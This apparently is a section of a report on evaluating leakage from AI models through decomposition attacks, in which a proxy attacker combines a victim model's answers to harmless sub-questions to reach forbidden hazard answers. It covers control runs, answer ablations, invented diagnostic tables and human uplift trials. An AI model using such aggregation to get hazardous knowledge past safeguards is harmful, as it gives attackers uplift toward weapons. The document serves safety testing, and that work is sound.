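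Such a test is a good guide to how well a proxy reads. A proxy that can't combine three facts about invented towns will probably struggle with three facts about chemistry, but one that can may still struggle with the chemistry. In the scenarios that Patil and colleagues wrote, the attacker matches clearly labelled facts in tables, and the plan lists the facts it needs. Someone reading a victim's answers about science has to decide which ones matter, notice when two of them use different terms for the same thing and recognise when the victim is wrong.

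Invented facts are much less useful than real ones for measuring how much a victim leaks. A real scientific fact is connected to many others, so a victim can give it away through answers about causes, effects and similar cases. An invented fact has only the connections that the tester wrote for it, so the score partly reflects how much the tester gave the victim to leak.

The victim may also protect invented secrets and real hazardous knowledge differently. Its training and filters cover real hazards, but an invented secret looks harmless unless the prompt says otherwise. The invented secret is also stored in the victim's prompt or memory, while its scientific knowledge comes from training. A victim that protects a user's diagnosis poorly might still protect information about dangerous chemistry well, or vice versa.

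Unpublished results from a harmless area of real science would come closer to the problem that testers care about. A laboratory's new measurements of an ordinary material are connected to published facts, but no proxy can have read them. A strong proxy might still predict some of them from general principles, and the baseline would show how many. The victim can't have learned the results in training either, so it would have to receive them in its prompt. The test therefore couldn't measure how guarding a prompt differs from guarding trained knowledge. Only a test on real forbidden questions can measure that, and there the proxy's own knowledge would again interfere with the estimate.

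## How a proxy can be checked

Even if a tester can't find a proxy that reads well and doesn't know the answer, they can find out how far a given proxy falls short. They do this with control runs, which repeat the test with one thing changed, usually the transcript, to help show what caused the proxy's score. To find out whether a person would gain as much as the proxy, the tester has to compare the proxy with people.

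### Control runs

Working in steps may help the proxy even if the victim's answers don't. To measure how much the steps alone help, the tester gives the proxy the same number of steps and the same room to write, but no answers from the victim. If the proxy gains as much as it did with the transcript, the victim probably contributed nothing. Jones and colleagues used this control, and so did Brown and colleagues when they had their proxy answer its own sub-questions. But a weak proxy will often answer its own sub-questions wrongly, and the mistakes may cancel out the benefit of working in steps. The tester can guard against this by also letting the proxy reason freely about the question at the same length.

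A score can also rise because extra text of any kind shifts the proxy's probabilities at random, stops it from refusing, or brings out something it had already learned. The tester can measure these effects together by giving the proxy a transcript of similar length from another question. If accuracy rises by 10 points with that transcript and by 30 with the transcript for the actual question, only about 20 points come from the content of the victim's answers. A transcript about cookery may be too easy for the proxy to ignore, while one from the same area of chemistry may contain real clues, so it is worth trying both.

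Fairoze and colleagues used controls of this kind for their secret numbers. They shuffled the secrets, and they also put several numbers of the same length in a model's context and told it to protect only one. Their decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance but did no better than chance on the others. A leakage tester could adapt this by having the proxy read a transcript and then attempt forbidden questions on other topics. Do and colleagues gave their simulated students misaligned feedback, which is similar to giving a proxy an unrelated transcript. Neither study used transcripts of sub-questions, so the case for using this control in a leakage test is inferred from how the scores behave.

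When the score is low, the most useful control is a complete transcript, one that the tester knows contains every fact the proxy needs. An easy version states the answer outright, so it tests only whether the proxy can find and use it. A harder version, which a proxy may fail even after passing the easy one, gives all the pieces but not the answer, as the host's three remarks about the party do, and tests whether the proxy can combine them.

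The tester should scatter the pieces among answers of normal length, because a tidy list of facts is easier to use than a real transcript. For a hazardous question, a complete transcript would be dangerous to write and store, so the tester can instead use harmless questions of similar difficulty from the same field, but then has to assume the proxy performs equally well on both.

Patil and colleagues came close to this control by recording whether their attacker reached the right conclusion after obtaining every fact. Brown and colleagues checked that several strong models agreed on each answer. Their agreement suggests that a capable model can answer the question, but it doesn't show that the proxy could do so from a good transcript. Testing the proxy on complete transcripts is therefore also an inference, though it follows closely from these studies.

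If the proxy gains from reading the answers, the tester can look for the source by removing one answer at a time and having the proxy read the rest. If removing one answer eliminates the gain, the tester should read that answer, because the victim may have stated the forbidden fact in it. If several removals each reduce the gain, the proxy probably combined the answers.

This control can mislead when answers overlap. If the tester removes the host's remark about the flight time, the guest is left with Lisbon and Rio. If the tester removes the remark about the language, she is left with Lisbon and Seville. But removing the remark about the climate changes nothing, because the remark about the language also rules out Oslo. Suppose the host had also said that the party was in Europe. Removing either that remark or the one about the flight time would then change nothing, but removing both would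 make Rio possible again.

Testers should therefore remove answers in groups as well. Six answers can form only 64 different transcripts, counting the empty one, and the victim doesn't have to answer anything again. This control is also an inference from the argument. Huang and colleagues did something related when they removed the sensitive records from the assistant's memory, but this changed the information available to the victim, not the reader's task.

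### Diagnosing a score of zero

The table gives invented results for four tests in which the victim's transcript seems to add nothing. Each figure is the average probability that the proxy gives the right answer to a four-option question.

| Test | No transcript | Unrelated transcript | Victim's transcript | Complete transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
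| C | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In test A, the proxy can use a good transcript, so the victim's transcript probably contained little it could use. Either the safeguards worked or the sub-questions were poor. A developer can find out which by sending the same sub-questions to a version of the victim without safeguards. If the new answers raise the proxy's score, the sub-questions were good and the safeguards blocked useful information. If they don't, the developer needs better sub-questions before drawing conclusions about the safeguards.

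The proxy in test B can't answer the questions even when it has all the information it needs, so the tester can learn nothing about the victim from its result of zero. Test C shows masking, because the proxy's starting score is so high that even a complete transcript barely raises it.

In test D, a tester who compared only the first and third columns would get zero and miss a leak. An unrelated transcript lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.35, which suggests that extra text by itself has this effect. The victim's transcript should lower it about as much, but the probability stays at 0.50, so the content of the victim's answers raised it by about 0.15.

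### Giving people the same transcripts

A proxy that passes every control may still gain more or less than the target attacker would. The most direct check is to give people and the proxy the same transcripts and compare their gains. Liusie and colleagues did this with passages from reading exams, and found that a model's gain predicted the students' gain poorly when the model could already answer without the passage.

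A similar experiment on leakage could use harmless questions. Each participant would attempt some questions with the victim's transcript, some with an unrelated transcript and some with none. No one would see the same question twice, so with 30 people and 60 questions, ten people would attempt each question in each condition. A second group could use a language model to help them read the transcripts, since a real attacker probably would.

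*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews how researchers check simulated people against real ones. In one of its examples, researchers measured how well people led teams of AI agents, then how well the same people led human teams, and found a correlation of 0.81. A tester could calculate the same correlation between the proxy's gains and people's gains across transcripts. If it were as high, the proxy would be useful for ranking victims. The tester would still have to compare the sizes of the gains, because the correlation would be just as high if the proxy always gained twice as much as people did.

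The tester should also compare gains at each level of difficulty. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with American participants in tests of AI agents. On tasks where the agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel in an average, making a proxy look more accurate than it is.

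Privacy studies suggest that people may be worse than language models at working out what a text reveals. In *Beyond Memorization*, models inferred personal details such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. Their first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of using people and in a fraction of the time. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans, who did only a little better than chance, to judge what a reader could infer from short texts. Judging what a text reveals is a different task from working out a particular answer, and neither study used transcripts of sub-questions. But the results are a reason not to rely on a person who skims a transcript and sees no leak.

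### What human trials measure

Researchers usually study the danger with people by running an uplift trial, which measures how much better participants do a task when they have access to a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes what was then the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, which spent eight weeks on five tasks modelled on a procedure in virology. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

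The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to models would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest decrease in the chance of success to a large increase.

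The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the completion rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised it from 6.6% to about 12%. A complete transcript similarly shows whether a leakage test could have found a leak if there had been one.

Counting only finished tasks also missed some progress. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. Measuring only the change in accuracy can miss a leak in the same way.

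*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much larger effect for work on a screen. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. This is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which the study incorrectly describes as 4.16 times more accurate. The sample was small. Ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 others did the coding and design tasks.

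These trials don't test aggregation directly, because participants could ask the models anything. In the on-screen study, 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, so some may have got forbidden answers just by asking. Their gains could therefore come from both harmless and forbidden answers. Participants could also gain little because they asked poor questions. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

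The laboratory results also depended on practical skill, which a proxy doesn't need. The comparison group could look up published facts online, while a proxy's baseline usually relies on memory. A transcript could therefore be useful even if the laboratory gain was small, and a large gain in a proxy test doesn't show that safe answers leaked. Both trials used models from 2025, which are well behind current ones.

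### How developers and institutes judge uplift

Developers have used human trials as well as automated tests when deciding on safeguards. According to the on-screen study, Anthropic ran trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The participants made notable gains on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard. The study also reports that earlier uplift trials were very small, some with 8 to 10 participants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the larger laboratory trial.

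Automated tests are easier to repeat for every new model. The UK's AISI developed Inspect, a free set of tools for running such tests. Both the on-screen study and Brown and colleagues used it for multiple-choice questions. Shared software makes scores easier to reproduce, but it can't show whether a model's score matches what a person would achieve.

The researchers who ran the on-screen human trial say that testing a model alone could underestimate or overestimate what people can do with it. The laboratory trial's researchers say that strong benchmark scores may overstate how much models help with physical work. They also warn against treating their own result as an estimate of the worst case, because users may become more skilled and developers may build better tools around the models. Policy-makers therefore can't use the laboratory result to dismiss a high leakage score.

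*UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores models that play the user in tests of AI agents, similarly warns that a high-scoring simulator may still underrepresent real users or adversarial behaviour. A model can follow its instructions faithfully and still imitate an attacker poorly.

### What a leakage report should state

A leakage score is hard to interpret without the details of the test. An invented but adequate summary might read:

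In October 2026, three proxies attempted 200 biology questions, with up to 12 calls to the victim model per question. They stood in for a science undergraduate helped by an open-weight model. With the relevant transcripts, the best proxy's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. It rose only to 44% with unrelated transcripts of the same length, and to 43% with equal thinking time and no transcript. The other two proxies gained 3 and 9 points. On harmless questions with complete transcripts, the best proxy scored 88%.

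The full report should give the exact version of each proxy, any training it had for the test, and how it generated text. In their October 2024 preprint, Glukhov and colleagues ran the attack five times per question with some randomness in the wording, but in the published version they ran it without that randomness.

To check the baseline, readers need the probabilities before and after the transcript, how the tester counted refusals, and which questions the tester left out. The entropy limit was 0.5 in the preprint and 0.25 in the other version. If both figures are in bits, they correspond to probabilities of about 0.93 and 0.97 on one option, so the two versions could have kept different questions. Stating the limit as a probability would make this easier to see.

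The report should state how many calls the proxy was allowed per question and whether the gain was still rising at the last call. Glukhov and colleagues allowed six calls and Brown and colleagues allowed twelve, so a higher score in the second study need not mean that its victim models were less safe. Reporting each proxy's gain as well as the maximum shows how much the result depends on the choice of proxy. The report should also give the test date and the victim model's version, because the estimate will go out of date.

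A description of the target attacker should cover their knowledge, money, time and access to other models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example that states a group's education and budget, which is specific enough for a reader to judge whether a proxy resembles that group. The report should also state whether anyone has compared the proxy with people who fit the description.

A tester can run these checks without publishing the dangerous material. Brown and colleagues published their method and scores but kept their questions under controlled access, and a tester can restrict access to transcripts in the same way.

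Before running the test, the tester should also decide how large a gain would be serious, and state that threshold in the report. Experts have not agreed on how much uplift for novices is meaningful, according to the paper on the laboratory trial. Without a threshold set in advance, a company could describe the same 17-point rise as reassuring or alarming once it had seen the result.
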